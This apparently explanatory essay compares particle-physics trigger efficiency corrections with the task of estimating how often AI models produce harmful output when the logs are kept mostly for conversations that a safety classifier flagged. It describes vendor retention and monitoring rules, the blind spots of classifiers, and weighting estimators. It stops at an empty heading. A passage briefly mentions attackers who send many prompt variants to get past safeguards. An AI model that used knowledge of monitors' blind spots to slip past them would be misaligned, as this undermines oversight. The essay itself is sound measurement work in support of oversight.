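# Trigger efficiency corrections and the true rate of harmful AI outputs

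## Particle triggers, safety classifiers and the rate to be estimated

Particle physicists use a trigger efficiency correction to estimate how many collisions of a given kind took place in a detector, based on the smaller number that the detector recorded. They need this correction because collider experiments discard nearly all of their data. A fast filter, called the trigger, examines each collision while the experiment runs and keeps the ones that look interesting. The recorded count is therefore too low, by an amount that differs for each kind of collision. If physicists know the probability that the trigger keeps a given kind of collision, they can estimate the original number by dividing the recorded count by that probability.

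Companies that run AI models filter their records in a similar way. A safety classifier, meaning a model that scores interactions for harm and flags those above a threshold, runs over the traffic. People or other models review the flagged interactions, while much of the rest is deleted or never read. Anyone who asks how often the AI model produces harmful output has the same problem as the physicists, because the surviving record was selected using signs of the harm they want to count. Below, an "event" is one unit that may or may not enter the record, whether a particle collision or an AI conversation.

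### What a trigger does

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends bunches of protons through one another every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Some of the slots for bunches are empty and some crossings produce no collision, so the working rate is about 30 million a second, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). LHCb, one of the four main detectors on the ring, specialises in particles that contain a heavy "b" or "c" quark. Each crossing gives it an event of up to 150 kilobytes, and the total comes to 32 terabits, or 4 terabytes, a second, as Aaij, Agapopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *A converged architecture for processing 32 Tbps of physics data in real-time*, report. A day of continuous running at that rate would produce about 350 petabytes. Permanent storage can take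 in something like 10 gigabytes a second, so all but one part in 400 of the data has to go. (These are the figures of the 2022–2026 run, and they will stay the latest for some time: CERN has switched the collider off for an upgrade and plans to operate the new version from 2030.)

LHCb selects events in two software stages. In the first, graphics processors reconstruct part of each event, mainly the paths of charged particles, and discard the event unless it meets at least one of a few criteria. Particles with a b quark travel a short way from the collision before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products do not point back to the collision point. One criterion accepts an event with a single track that misses the collision point by a clear margin and has high momentum perpendicular to the beam. Another requires two tracks that meet away from the collision point. A third accepts a pair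 of muons, heavy relatives of the electron, with a high combined mass, wherever they originate.

Events that pass the first stage are stored on about 30 petabytes of disk while software aligns and calibrates the detector. At the first stage's output rate of 100 gigabytes a second, reported in *TriggerCalib* (Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues, 2025), the disks could hold three or four days of data. At the full input rate of 4 terabytes a second, they would fill in about two hours. The second stage then reconstructs each event at the quality used in final analyses and applies about 1,000 selections, each tuned to one topic in physics. Tens of thousands of events a second pass this stage, according to *Feebly Interacting Particles* (2025). Published figures for the first stage do not quite agree. Albrecht and colleagues report a 40-fold cut in data, and Aaij and colleagues give a ratio of 30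 to 1. *The LHCb Experiment* (2026), a review of the whole detector, says each stage cuts the number of events by a factor of 20. The overall reduction is about 400-fold both in the review and in the data rates of Albrecht and colleagues.

Other detectors have to select events using much less information. ATLAS, a general-purpose detector on the same ring, has a first stage of custom electronics that uses coarse signals from two parts of the detector and decides within 2.5 microseconds. *The ATLAS trigger system for LHC Run 3 and trigger performance* (ATLAS collaboration, 2024) reports that this stage reduces 40 million crossings a second to 100,000, and that software reduces those to about 3,000. LHCb also had a hardware stage until its designers raised the collision rate fivefold. At the higher rate, the hardware would have needed stricter thresholds, which would have cancelled the gain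 from the extra collisions.

A trigger is a filter that quickly decides whether to keep each event, often on partial information. A rejection cannot be reversed because, as Aaij and colleagues stress, only the selected data will be available for later analysis. The ATLAS collaboration describes the aim as recording as few events as possible while keeping a high efficiency for the processes of interest. A trigger that does this well produces a highly unrepresentative record by design. According to Albrecht and colleagues, LHCb's trigger selects one common decay of the B⁺ meson, a particle with a b quark, about ten times a second in Run 3. That rate depends on both the decay and the filter, so to work out how often the decay took place, physicists must also know what share of these decays the filter discarded.

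### How an AI log comes to be selected

An AI company is constrained by privacy and by the small number of people it allows to read its customers' conversations, rather than by disk space. If a conversation takes ten kilobytes of text, ten million of them fill 100 gigabytes, the amount that LHCb's first stage passes on every second.

The filter is nonetheless much like a trigger. Anthropic builds its safety classifiers by prompting or specially training versions of its Claude models to detect particular types of policy violation in real time. It uses several of these classifiers, just as a trigger has many selections. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage arrangement, adopted for the same reason as LHCb's, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more compute.

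How long Anthropic keeps a conversation depends on the product and on whether the conversation is flagged. For the consumer versions of Claude, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. If the automated safety systems flag the chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The default is shorter for businesses that connect their own software to the models through Anthropic's programming interface (the API). According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic deletes their inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the customer uses a service that stores them for longer, the two sides have agreed otherwise, or Anthropic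 needs the material to enforce its policy or obey the law. The same two-year and seven-year limits apply to flagged chats.

So for ordinary API traffic, the log may contain both flagged and unflagged text for the first month. For up to 23 months after that, what remains is mostly flagged text. Then the text is deleted too, and only scores remain, for up to five more years. These scores are of limited use because a grader (the person or model that decides afterwards whether an output was harmful) can't check a score without its text.

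The scores of unflagged conversations would have been somewhat useful here because they would show how much traffic fell just below the threshold. Anthropic's older rules, *Data input controls and audit*, had the company keep classification scores for seven years "for all products" and did not limit this to flagged conversations. The current wording applies the seven-year period only to flagged conversations.

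Since June 9, 2026, a different rule has covered Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes the generally available Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for organisations that had previously arranged for it to store nothing. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and a system that checks each request without storing it will have trouble detecting this.

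For those 30 days the complete traffic is stored, which never happens at LHCb. But by default no Anthropic employee can read it. A small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for instance when the automated systems have flagged the content. After 30 days, automatic deletion removes everything except flagged data and data that the law requires Anthropic to keep. Until then, the selection is in what people read rather than in what the company stores. This makes little difference to estimating a rate as long as nobody reads the rest, but it leaves open the possibility of drawing a random sample before the deletion.

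The 30-day rule also has gaps. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with no retention for a limited time, although the real-time classifiers still run on their traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the planned replacement for this exception. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and the flags will go straight to them without an Anthropic employee needing to look. The flagged log for that part of the traffic would presumably be split among the customers.

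Other companies follow variations of the same pattern. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of its API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the strictest version, under which the company retains no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. However, OpenAI reserves the right to put such a customer under what it calls Safety Retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read only the content that its classifiers detect as a potential violation. Safety Retention therefore works as a trigger, because a conversation can be recorded only if a classifier flags it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models among others through its cloud, adds a second selection step. When its monitoring detects signs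 of abuse, a sample of the customer's prompts and completions may go to review, and human reviewers can open only data that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern of use.

Some unflagged text is still kept for years. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if users have sent feedback on them, and may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if users allow training on them. But users make these choices for their own reasons, and someone trying to get harmful output from a model has little reason to send feedback. These choices therefore also select which conversations are kept, with probabilities that nobody has set.

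### Efficiency, purity, flag rate and true rate

Suppose a company handles 10,000,000 conversations, of which 10,000 contain a harmful output. In practice, nobody would know the number of harmful conversations. In 6,000 of them the harm is explicit, and the classifier flags 95% of these. In 3,000 the harm is indirect, with less revealing wording, and the classifier flags 40%. The classifier never flags the kind of harm in the remaining 1,000.

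| Kind of conversation | Number | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, explicit | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 | 95% |
| Harmful, indirect | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 40% |
| Harmful, never flagged | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| All harmful | 10,000 | 6,900 | 3,100 | 69% |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 23,100 | 9,966,900 | 0.23% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 30,000 | 9,970,000 | 0.3% |

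To keep things simple at first, the classifier only flags conversations and never blocks them, and a grader reads all 30,000 flagged conversations without making a mistake. The company deletes the other 9,970,000 but keeps a count of them.

The *true rate* is the share of all conversations that contain a harmful output, here 10,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.1%. Epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers call it prevalence. The *flag rate* is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, here 30,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.3%. *Efficiency*, which machine-learning researchers call recall or sensitivity, is the probability that the filter selects an event of the kind sought, here 6,900 in 10,000, or 69%. *Purity*, which they call precision, is the share of selected events that are of the kind sought, here 6,900 in 30,000, or 23%.

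Efficiency and purity have the same numerator, the number of harmful conversations that the classifier caught, which is why people confuse them. Purity divides that number by the number of conversations in the flagged log, which the company has, while efficiency divides it by the number of all harmful conversations, including 3,100 that the company has deleted. Physicists face the same problem. Albrecht and colleagues define a trigger's efficiency as the number of events that pass it divided by the total number, "triggered and not-triggered", and much of their paper is about how to estimate that ratio when the recorded data are almost all events that some trigger selected.

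The flag rate is the easiest figure for a company to publish, but it is a bad guide to the true rate. In the example it is three times too high, even though the classifier misses almost a third of the harm. Missed harm lowers the flag rate and false flags raise it, and the false flags have the larger effect because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The classifier wrongly flags only about one harmless conversation in 430, yet more than three quarters of its flags are false. With another threshold the two errors might happen to cancel, giving a flag rate of 0.1%, but nobody could tell from the flag rate alone that this was luck. Rates reported for systems in use are of the same sort. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, which measures the burden on users rather than the share of traffic that was harmful.

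Changes in the flag rate are also an unreliable guide to changes in harm. Anthropic found that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons wrongly flagged some about recent events in the Middle East. Suppose that in the running example a news story leads to 30,000 extra false flags, with no change in total traffic. The flag rate doubles to 0.6% and purity halves to 11.5%, while the true rate and the efficiency stay the same. A new threshold can have a similar effect, and companies do adjust their classifiers. Anthropic says that tuning its biology classifiers to balance false alarms against missed cases takes time and repeated attempts.

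Purity cannot replace efficiency either, because it depends on how common harmful conversations are. If only 1,000 of the ten million conversations were harmful instead of 10,000, with the same mix of harmful conversations, the same classifier would still catch 69% of them, or 690, and would still flag about 23,100 harmless ones. Purity would drop from 23% to about 3%, and a reviewer who saw only the log might well conclude that the classifier had become worse, even though its performance had not changed.

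Efficiency is only partly a property of the classifier, so a single laboratory measurement of it may not hold in use. The 69% is an average over the three kinds of harm, and it changes with their proportions. If 3,000 of the harmful conversations were explicit and 6,000 indirect, the same classifier would flag 2,850 explicit and 2,400 indirect conversations, and its efficiency would be 52.5%. The log also distorts these proportions. Explicit cases make up 60% of the harm in the example but 83% of the harm in the log, and the third kind, which makes up 10% of the harm, does not appear in the log.

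One relation ties the four together. The harmful conversations that the classifier caught, as a share of all traffic, are equal to the flag rate times the purity, and also to the true rate times the efficiency:

flag rate × purity = true rate × efficiency

In the example, both sides equal 0.069%. The company can calculate the left side from its log and its count of conversations, and if the grader makes no mistakes, that figure is a lower bound on the true rate. The physicists' correction, in its simplest form, divides this lower bound by the efficiency. With the correct efficiency of 0.69, the result is the true rate of 0.1%.

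But an efficiency of 34.5% would fit the same 30,000 logged conversations just as well. The true rate would then be 0.2%, with 20,000 harmful conversations instead of 10,000. A company that has deleted the rest still knows that there were 6,900 confirmed cases among ten million conversations, but it can't tell from those numbers whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.2%.

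## The turn-on curve of a threshold

Physicists need to know how the efficiency varies with the quantity the trigger selects on, such as energy or momentum, and not just its average, such as the 69% in the running example. They plot efficiency against that quantity to get a *turn-on curve*, which climbs from near zero for weak signals to a level stretch, the *plateau*, for strong ones. The curve shows which events need almost no correction and how large a correction the others need.

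### Why a sharp threshold gives a gradual curve

The trigger acts on an *online variable*, a quick estimate that it calculates while the experiment runs. Later, with more computing time and better calibration, physicists calculate an *offline variable*, a more accurate estimate of the same quantity. Pollmann (2019), in *Estimating the efficiency turn-on curve for a constant-threshold trigger*, gives the example of the dark matter detector DEAP-3600, which records an event whenever the signal from its light detectors passes a fixed level. Physicists later convert the signal into a number of photoelectrons (electrons that the light has knocked loose in the sensors), correcting for differences in gain between sensors and for drift over time. The trigger's sharp cutoff in the online variable is blurred in the offline variable, because two events with the same number of photoelectrons can produce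 online signals on opposite sides of the level, and only the event above it is recorded.

The two variables can also differ in scale. ATLAS corrects the energies of jets (sprays of particles from quarks and gluons) in its software stage but not in its first stage, which is hardware. A first-stage threshold of 100 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for both energy and momentum) therefore reaches 50% efficiency only for jets of about 160 GeV, according to *The ATLAS trigger system for LHC Run 3*.

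Pollmann derives the shape of the curve for a simple model. Call the online variable x, the threshold θ and the offline variable y. Events with the same x have values of y that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean ax and standard deviation σ. The number a converts one scale into the other; for the ATLAS jets it would be 1.6. Now take an event with a known y. If all values of x are equally common, its x was probably near y/a, give or take σ/a. The efficiency at y is the probability that x was at least θ, which is the part of this second bell curve that lies above θ:

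efficiency(y) = ½ [1 + erf((y − aθ) / (√2 σ))]

Here erf is the error function, which expresses areas under a bell curve and rises from −1 to 1. The efficiency therefore rises from 0 to 1 and passes 50% at y = aθ. A larger σ makes the rise more gradual.

Pollmann plots the case a = 0.2, θ = 100 and σ = 3, so the threshold corresponds to y = 20. The efficiency is 50% there, 84% at y = 23 and 99% at about y = 27. Below the threshold, it is 16% at y = 17 and 2% at y = 14. The trigger therefore misses about one in six events at y = 23, even though they are well above the nominal threshold.

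Real curves are less regular. If the online estimate becomes less precise at high values, the upper part of the curve stretches to the right, as *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) explains. And the plateau need not be at 100%. *Performance of the ATLAS RPC detector and Level-1 muon barrel trigger* (2021) gives a complete measured curve for a first-stage muon trigger with a nominal threshold of 20 GeV:

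| Muon momentum across the beam (GeV) | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 8–10 | 3.7% |
| 10–12 | 10.1% |
| 12–14 | 26.8% |
| 14–16 | 46.5% |
| 16–18 | 59.4% |
| 18–20 | 65.7% |
| 20–25 | 69.0% |
| 25–85 | about 70% |

The curve stops rising at 70%, largely because the trigger chambers have gaps for magnet coils, supports and pipes. A muon that passes through a gap leaves too few signals to fire the trigger, however high its momentum.

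The "20 GeV" in the name marks the start of the plateau, and the curve reaches half its final height at about 14 GeV. ATLAS has since changed this convention, and in the 2022–2026 run the number in a first-stage trigger's name marks the 50% point, according to *The ATLAS trigger system for LHC Run 3*. Someone who compares thresholds across the two periods without knowing this would think ATLAS had loosened its triggers.

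Of the candidates that the 20 GeV trigger accepted, 88% did not match any muon above 20 GeV, and 28% did not match any above 3 GeV. The trigger accepts only a few percent of muons at 8–10 GeV, but muons this far below the threshold are so common that a few percent of them is still a large number. Similarly, if mild cases of harm greatly outnumber severe ones, a log of flagged outputs will fill up with mild cases, even if each has only a small chance of being flagged.

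### Staying on the plateau or correcting below it

The more cautious way to use a turn-on curve is to analyse only events on the plateau. *Measurement of the double-differential inclusive jet cross section in proton-proton collisions* (2024) did this with data from CMS, the other general-purpose detector at the LHC. It counted jets using three triggers with thresholds of 40, 60 and 80 GeV, but used their data only above 55, 75 and 105 GeV respectively, where the measured efficiencies were above 99.9%. The trigger then has almost no effect on the result, so the analysis doesn't need the exact shape of the rise. *Measurement of inclusive dijet cross-sections in proton-proton collisions* (2025), a similar ATLAS study of pairs of jets, required 99.5% efficiency.

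The start of the plateau can shift, so physicists have to keep measuring it. In *Measurement of event shape variables using charged particles inside jets* (2026), the CMS collaboration lists where eight triggers reached 99% efficiency in each of three years. The trigger with a 60 GeV threshold reached that level at 66 GeV in 2016, 84 GeV in 2017 and 83 GeV in 2018, because running conditions and the trigger software had changed. Applying the 2016 value to the 2017 data would have included jets from the rising part of the curve as if they needed no correction. For all three years, CMS used the 2018 values, which it considered the most conservative.

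This caution means losing the data below the plateau, which are the data that matter for some questions. The J/ψ, a particle made of a c quark and its antiparticle, often decays into muons of only a few GeV. In *Measurement of J/ψ-jet correlations in pp and Pb+Pb collisions* (2026), ATLAS physicists therefore corrected for the efficiency of each muon. At the two ends of the detector, the efficiency rises from 50% at 4 GeV to 90% at 10 GeV. In the middle section, it rises from 60% to 70% over the same range. For collisions between protons, they multiplied the efficiencies of the two muons to get the efficiency of the pair. If both muons are at an end of the detector and have 4 GeV each, the pair has an efficiency of about 25%, so each recorded pair counts as about four.

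These corrections become less reliable further down the curve. Suppose 1,000 events took place at each of five values of y in Pollmann's example. The last column of the table shows what happens if the physicists place the whole curve half a unit too far to the right, with its midpoint at y = 20.5 instead of 20.

| y | Efficiency | Events recorded | Statistical uncertainty | Overestimate from the misplaced curve |
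|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.3% | 23 | 21% | 50% |
| 17 | 16% | 159 | 8% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 500 | 4.5% | 15% |
| 23 | 84% | 841 | 3.4% | 5% |
| 27 | 99% | 990 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

More data would reduce the statistical uncertainty but leave the last column unchanged. Physicists who correct inside the rising part of the curve therefore spend a lot of effort on the curve, and they usually don't correct below some minimum efficiency.

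An analysis can also combine the two approaches. CDF, a particle detector at Fermilab, had triggers that required both jets and missing transverse energy, an imbalance left when particles such as neutrinos escape undetected. *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method* (2012) describes an analysis that kept only events whose jets were on the plateau, then corrected along the turn-on curve in missing transverse energy. The analysis needed nine curves because it used three triggers with three stages each.

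### Obtaining the curve from triggered data alone

Physicists normally measure a turn-on curve with events recorded by some means other than the trigger under study. Collecting these events can take time away from the experiment. A calibration run for DEAP-3600, for example, takes about 48 hours, during which the detector cannot search for dark matter. Pollmann's method instead recovers the curve from ordinary triggered data. It would be the most useful method for a flagged log, where such data may be all that is available.

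It works as follows:

1. Sort the recorded events into a grid, with the online variable x along one side and the offline variable y along the other.
2. Divide the count in each cell by the total number of events with the same x. Every value of x above the threshold now carries the same weight, however common it was.
3. For each y, add up the results over all x. If y is high, every x that could plausibly have produced it is above the threshold, and the sum has the same value whatever y is. In the Gaussian model this value is 1/a, or 5 in the example. If y is lower, some of the contributions would have come from values of x below the threshold. These are missing, so the sum is smaller. At y = 20 it is 2.5.
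4. Fit a horizontal line to the level part and divide all the sums by its height. At y = 20 this gives 2.5/5, or 50%, as the formula requires.

The method thus uses the level part as a standard for what the sums would have been without a trigger. Pollmann gives five conditions for this to work:

1. The trigger decides on x alone, and x is known for every event.
2. The efficiency as a function of x is a step: 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.
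3. The recorded data cover the rising part of the curve and enough of the plateau to fit its height.
4. For events with the same x, the distribution of y has the same form at every x that matters.
5. The mean of y rises in a straight line with x, and the width of the distribution is constant or changes in a straight line.

If the last of these fails, the sums may never level off, which the physicist will notice. The fourth is harder to check, so Pollmann recommends comparing the result with a conventional calibration where possible. After that, the method can be used to track the curve between calibrations.

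The second step has another limitation that the list leaves out. Giving all values of x the same weight is harmless if the number of events changes slowly with x. But suppose that in the Gaussian example the number halves with every 20 units of x. An event at y = 20 is then more likely to have come from below the threshold, because there are more events there, so the real efficiency at y = 20 is about 30%, but the method still gives 50%.

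### The same method on a classifier's log

For an AI log, the online variable is the safety classifier's score and the threshold is the score at which it flags. The natural offline variable is a severity grade that a careful grader assigns afterwards. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, built a test set that comes close to providing turn-on curves on this scale. They wrote rubrics for 11 harmful topics, each with four levels of severity. For privacy invasion, for example, a response that merely discusses the subject is at level 1, general instructions are at level 2, detailed instructions at level 3 and instructions ready for use at level 4. People graded 988 responses that language models had written for the purpose, and the researchers recorded how often various classifiers detected the harm:

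| Classifier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 10% | 46% | 77% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| ShieldGemma | 15% | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| BingoGuard | 19% | 75% | 95% | 97% |

These look like trigger curves, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. WildGuard and LlamaGuard3 do slightly worse at level 4 than at level 3, and some triggers also lose efficiency at the high end. For example, an ATLAS trigger that requires four jets loses efficiency at high momentum because its first stage merges jets that are close together. The poor results at level 1 partly reflect the choice of policy, since other definitions of harm would count many of those responses as safe.

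But these rates come from a test set in which the researchers knew about every harmful response, including those the classifiers missed. A company with only a flagged log would have to get the curve by Pollmann's method, so it matters whether such a log meets its conditions.

Whether the score is known depends mainly on access. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, return a decision without an explicit score for how unsafe a text is. An outside auditor who had only those decisions could not carry out the first step. The company that runs a classifier can store the scores or rerun the same version on the stored text. The condition that the decision depends on one score alone is harder to meet, because companies such as Anthropic run several classifiers at once and any of them can add a conversation to the log. The company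 would have to apply the method to each classifier separately, using only the conversations it flagged.

With a fixed threshold, flagging is a clean step function of the score. If the company has moved the threshold, it can divide the log into periods in which the threshold was constant. If people review only a sample of the flagged conversations, the company also needs to know the sampling fraction. A log with thousands of confirmed cases is probably large enough, but four severity levels are too few. They put only two points on the plateau, which isn't enough to tell whether it is level, so the grader would need a finer scale.

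A more serious obstacle is that a classifier's score may say little about severity. Yin and colleagues took the probability that a classifier assigns to the word "unsafe" as its score and found that it was only weakly correlated with severity. For LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard, the average score was above 0.9 at all four levels. (This must be an average over flagged responses, since LlamaGuard3 flagged only a tenth of the responses at level 1.) The test set contained 279 requests with several responses each, and for 56 to 80 of these requests, depending on the classifier, the order of the scores did not match the order of severity. The score seems to measure how sure the classifier is that a text breaks the rules, not how bad the text is. If so, x and y are not two estimates of the same quantity. The grid would then show a shapeless cloud instead of a narrow band, and the sums might never reach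 a plateau.

Rescaling the scores won't solve this. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that six general-purpose language models were all overconfident as moderators, and that a simple rescaling made their confidence much more realistic. But the rescaling left the items in the same order, so a mild case that scored above a severe one would still do so. A company could instead train its classifier to score severity directly. Yin and colleagues trained their model to predict the severity levels as well, with fair success. The severity grades also contain errors, since agreement was only moderate to substantial when several people graded the same 200 responses.

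Even if a company has a score that tracks severity closely, a fine-grained severity scale and a large log, the method can give the true rate only if the company knows the efficiency at the plateau. The last step divides by the height of the level part of the curve and calls the result 100%. Pollmann says in a footnote that this assumes one knows that the efficiency approaches exactly 1, and that another value is easy to put in at this step. The triggered data can't provide that value, because they show where the curve levels off but not how high the plateau is.

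To see what this means in numbers, change the running example so that 4,000 of the 10,000 harmful outputs, instead of 1,000, are of a kind that the score ignores. They make up 40% of the harm at every severity. For the other 6,000, the classifier follows Pollmann's curve exactly, and all the harm falls at three severities:

| Severity y | Harmful outputs | Of a kind the score responds to | Flagged | Real efficiency | Efficiency from the method | Corrected number |
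|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 50% | 3,000 |
| 23 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,512 | 50% | 84% | 1,800 |
| 27 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,188 | 59% | 99% | 1,200 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 42% | – | 6,000 |

The real plateau is at 60%, but the method sets it to 100%, so the company reports a rate of 0.06% instead of 0.1%. The statistical uncertainty on the 6,000 is only about 100, so the report would look very precise. Using only the most severe cases would not help, because the 1,200 at y = 27 are also only 60% of the true number.

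The company could not detect the error from its log. The sums level off as they should, and the rising part has the right shape. Many severe cases have very low scores, which violates the condition that the distribution of y has the same form at every x, but these cases are all below the threshold, where the log has no events. The ATLAS muon trigger would cause the same error. Muons that pass through the gaps leave no trace in its data, so Pollmann's method would put its 70% plateau at 100%. The ATLAS physicists know the real figure because they measured it with pairs of muons from Z boson decays. One muon was enough to get the event recorded, so they could check whether the trigger had also detected the other.

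The 40% figure is invented, but some real classifiers do have large blind spots. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and in Hu's tests it missed 50.2% of the harmful items. *BELLS-O* (2026) measured detection rates for 11 categories of harm, with 100 harmful examples in each. OpenAI's omni-moderation detected 95% in two categories, 46% in privacy and 38% in its worst category. Each rate pools mild and severe examples, so severity may explain some of the difference between categories, but probably not all of it. Better classifiers have smaller blind spots. The strict version of Qwen3Guard detected at least 85% in every category.

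A company could take the height of the plateau from such tests and enter it by hand, as Pollmann's footnote allows, but the value would depend on which test it chose. ShieldGemma detected 94% of the severe responses in the test set of Yin and colleagues, but only about half of all harmful items in Hu's. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Hu's items came from several older collections and were not graded by severity. Still, much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of harm in each test. As with the 69%, the right value depends on the mixture of harm in the company's own traffic, which the company can't determine from a flagged log.

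In *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson* (2011), physicists at CDF fitted their turn-on curves with four free parameters: the midpoint, the width, the lowest value and the height of the plateau. They could fit the height rather than assume it because they used events that a separate muon trigger had recorded, whether or not the missing-energy triggers they were studying had fired. They could therefore count the events that those triggers had missed.

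## Weighting recorded events to recover the original number

Dividing a count by an efficiency means counting each recorded event as more than one. At an efficiency of 40%, each recorded event counts as 2.5 original events. This number is the *event weight*, and the sum of the weights estimates the original number of events.

### Prescales and efficiencies

Lendermann, Haller and colleagues set out the recipe in *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis* (2009). It corrects for two kinds of loss. One is inefficiency. The other is deliberate: if a trigger accepts more events than the experiment can store, physicists set a *prescale* d, and the system keeps only one in d of the accepted events on average. An event for which the trigger has efficiency ε passes both steps with probability ε/d. Its weight w is the inverse of that probability:

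w = d / ε

original number = sum of all w

statistical uncertainty = √(sum of all w²)

Prescales can be huge. *Measurement of multijet azimuthal correlations and determination of the strong coupling* (2024) lists how much collision data each CMS jet trigger effectively sampled in 2016. The trigger with a threshold of 450 GeV had no prescale. The 400 GeV trigger sampled about 1/7 as much data, the 80 GeV trigger about 1/33,500 and the 40 GeV trigger about 1/670,000. An event from the 40 GeV trigger therefore has a weight of about 670,000. Physicists can discard most of these events because jets of such low energy are extremely common. The ATLAS paper *Measurement of inclusive dijet cross-sections in proton-proton collisions* also weights events by prescale. Without the weights, its distribution would have jumped wherever the analysis switched triggers.

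Reviewers who read one in ten flagged conversations are applying a prescale of 10. Correcting for the prescale is easier than correcting for the efficiency, because the prescale is a chosen number, whereas the efficiency has to be measured. For the same reason, Lendermann and colleagues advise physicists that they may change prescales freely but should rarely redefine a trigger, since each new definition needs its own efficiency measurement. A company could likewise change the share of flagged conversations its reviewers read from week to week, as long as it recorded the share, but it would need to measure the efficiency again if it retrained the classifier.

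The system should choose at random which events to keep. If it keeps every hundredth event instead, it leaves a remainder at the end of each run (a period of stable data-taking), and two similar triggers that count in step will tend to keep the same events.

### Why the sum is right on average

Number all the events that took place from 1 to N, whether or not the trigger recorded them. Let π be the probability that a particular event enters the record, and let δ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

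1. The sum of the weights is the sum of δ/π over all N events, because the missing events contribute 0.
2. Over many repetitions, the average of δ is π.
3. The average of the sum is therefore the sum of π/π, which is N.

This argument isn't specific to particles. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed the same estimator for surveys in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. Each unit has a value y, such as a household's income, and a probability π of being selected. The sum of y/π over the sample estimates the population total, or the number of units if y is set to 1, as physicists do when they count events.

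For an AI log, y is 1 if the grader finds a harmful output and 0 if not. The 23,100 harmless conversations in the running example's log then add nothing to the sum, so the company only needs to know the classifier's efficiency for harmful conversations.

The proof requires only that π be above zero for every unit, a condition the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* states explicitly. An event with π = 0 is never recorded, so no weight can correct for its absence.

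Survey statisticians choose the selection probabilities before they draw the sample, so they know them exactly. Physicists choose only the prescale and have to measure the efficiency. A company with a log of flagged outputs likewise has to measure what fraction of harmful outputs get flagged.

### The statistical uncertainty

Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, explain where the square root comes from. Suppose n recorded events all have weight w. If events occur independently, n fluctuates by about √n, so their contribution to the sum, wn, fluctuates by about w√n. Squaring this gives w²n, or w² per event. Squared uncertainties of independent contributions add, so the rule also works when the weights differ.

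Events with unequal weights give a less precise total than the same number of events with equal weights. Bohm and Zech measure this loss as the number of equally weighted events that would give the same relative uncertainty. In one of their examples, each of 50 events has a weight of 1 with 80% probability and 10 with 20% probability. These 50 events are equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted events, because the sum depends so much on how many events have a weight of 10.

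Lendermann and colleagues ran a simulation to show how physicists can avoid some of this. It had 20 runs of 1,000 to 1,500 events each and a fully efficient trigger. The prescale was between 1 and 5 in half of the runs and about 100 in the other half, which represented bad running conditions. They first weighted each event by the prescale of its own run. Then they gave all events the same average weight, the total amount of collision data divided by the amount the trigger effectively sampled. Both methods reproduced the original distribution, but the average weight gave a smaller uncertainty and a much smoother curve.

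A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 20 runs of 1,250 events each, with a prescale of exactly 3 in the first ten and 100 in the others. The trigger then records about 4,167 events in the first ten runs and 125 in the others. With separate weights, the estimate is 25,000 ± 1,135, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 125 events with a weight of 100. Giving every event the average weight of 5.8 leaves the estimate at 25,000 but reduces the uncertainty to 382. Equal weights give the smallest uncertainty for a given sum of weights because they minimize the sum of squares.

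However, averaging works only if the process being counted is equally common in all runs, relative to the amount of data. This is true of collisions, since the laws of physics don't change from one run to the next, but it may not be true of harmful conversations. Suppose that in the running example, 2,300 of the log's 6,900 harmful conversations are in the first five million conversations and 4,600 are in the second five million. Reviewers read every flag in the first half, but in the second half they can't keep up and read one in ten, so they find 2,300 and then 460 harmful conversations. Separate weights of 1 and 10 give the correct total, 6,900 ± 220. The average weight of 1.82 gives 5,018 ± 96, which is almost 1,900 too low even though its uncertainty is less than half as large.

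### Correcting the running example

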